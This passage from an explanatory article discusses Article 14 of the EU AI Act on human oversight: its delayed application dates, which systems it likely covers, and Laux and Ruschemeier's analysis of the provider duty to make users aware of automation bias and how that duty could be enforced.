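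Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

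The article probably would not cover most of the tools described here, such as a dashboard that suggests severity scores to red-teamers. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, CV sorting and remote biometric identification, but not content moderation or red-team review. The article could, however, cover software that suggests exam marks to teachers.

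*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the bias can also come from workload, incentives and training, which are controlled by the organisation using the system. A provider might meet the duty with a warning much like the videos that made no significant difference to radiologists.

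Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. That may be impossible for a single past decision, but a random blind audit would provide much of the missing comparison across many decisions. Their proposal that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias would be one way to bring such audits into the law.
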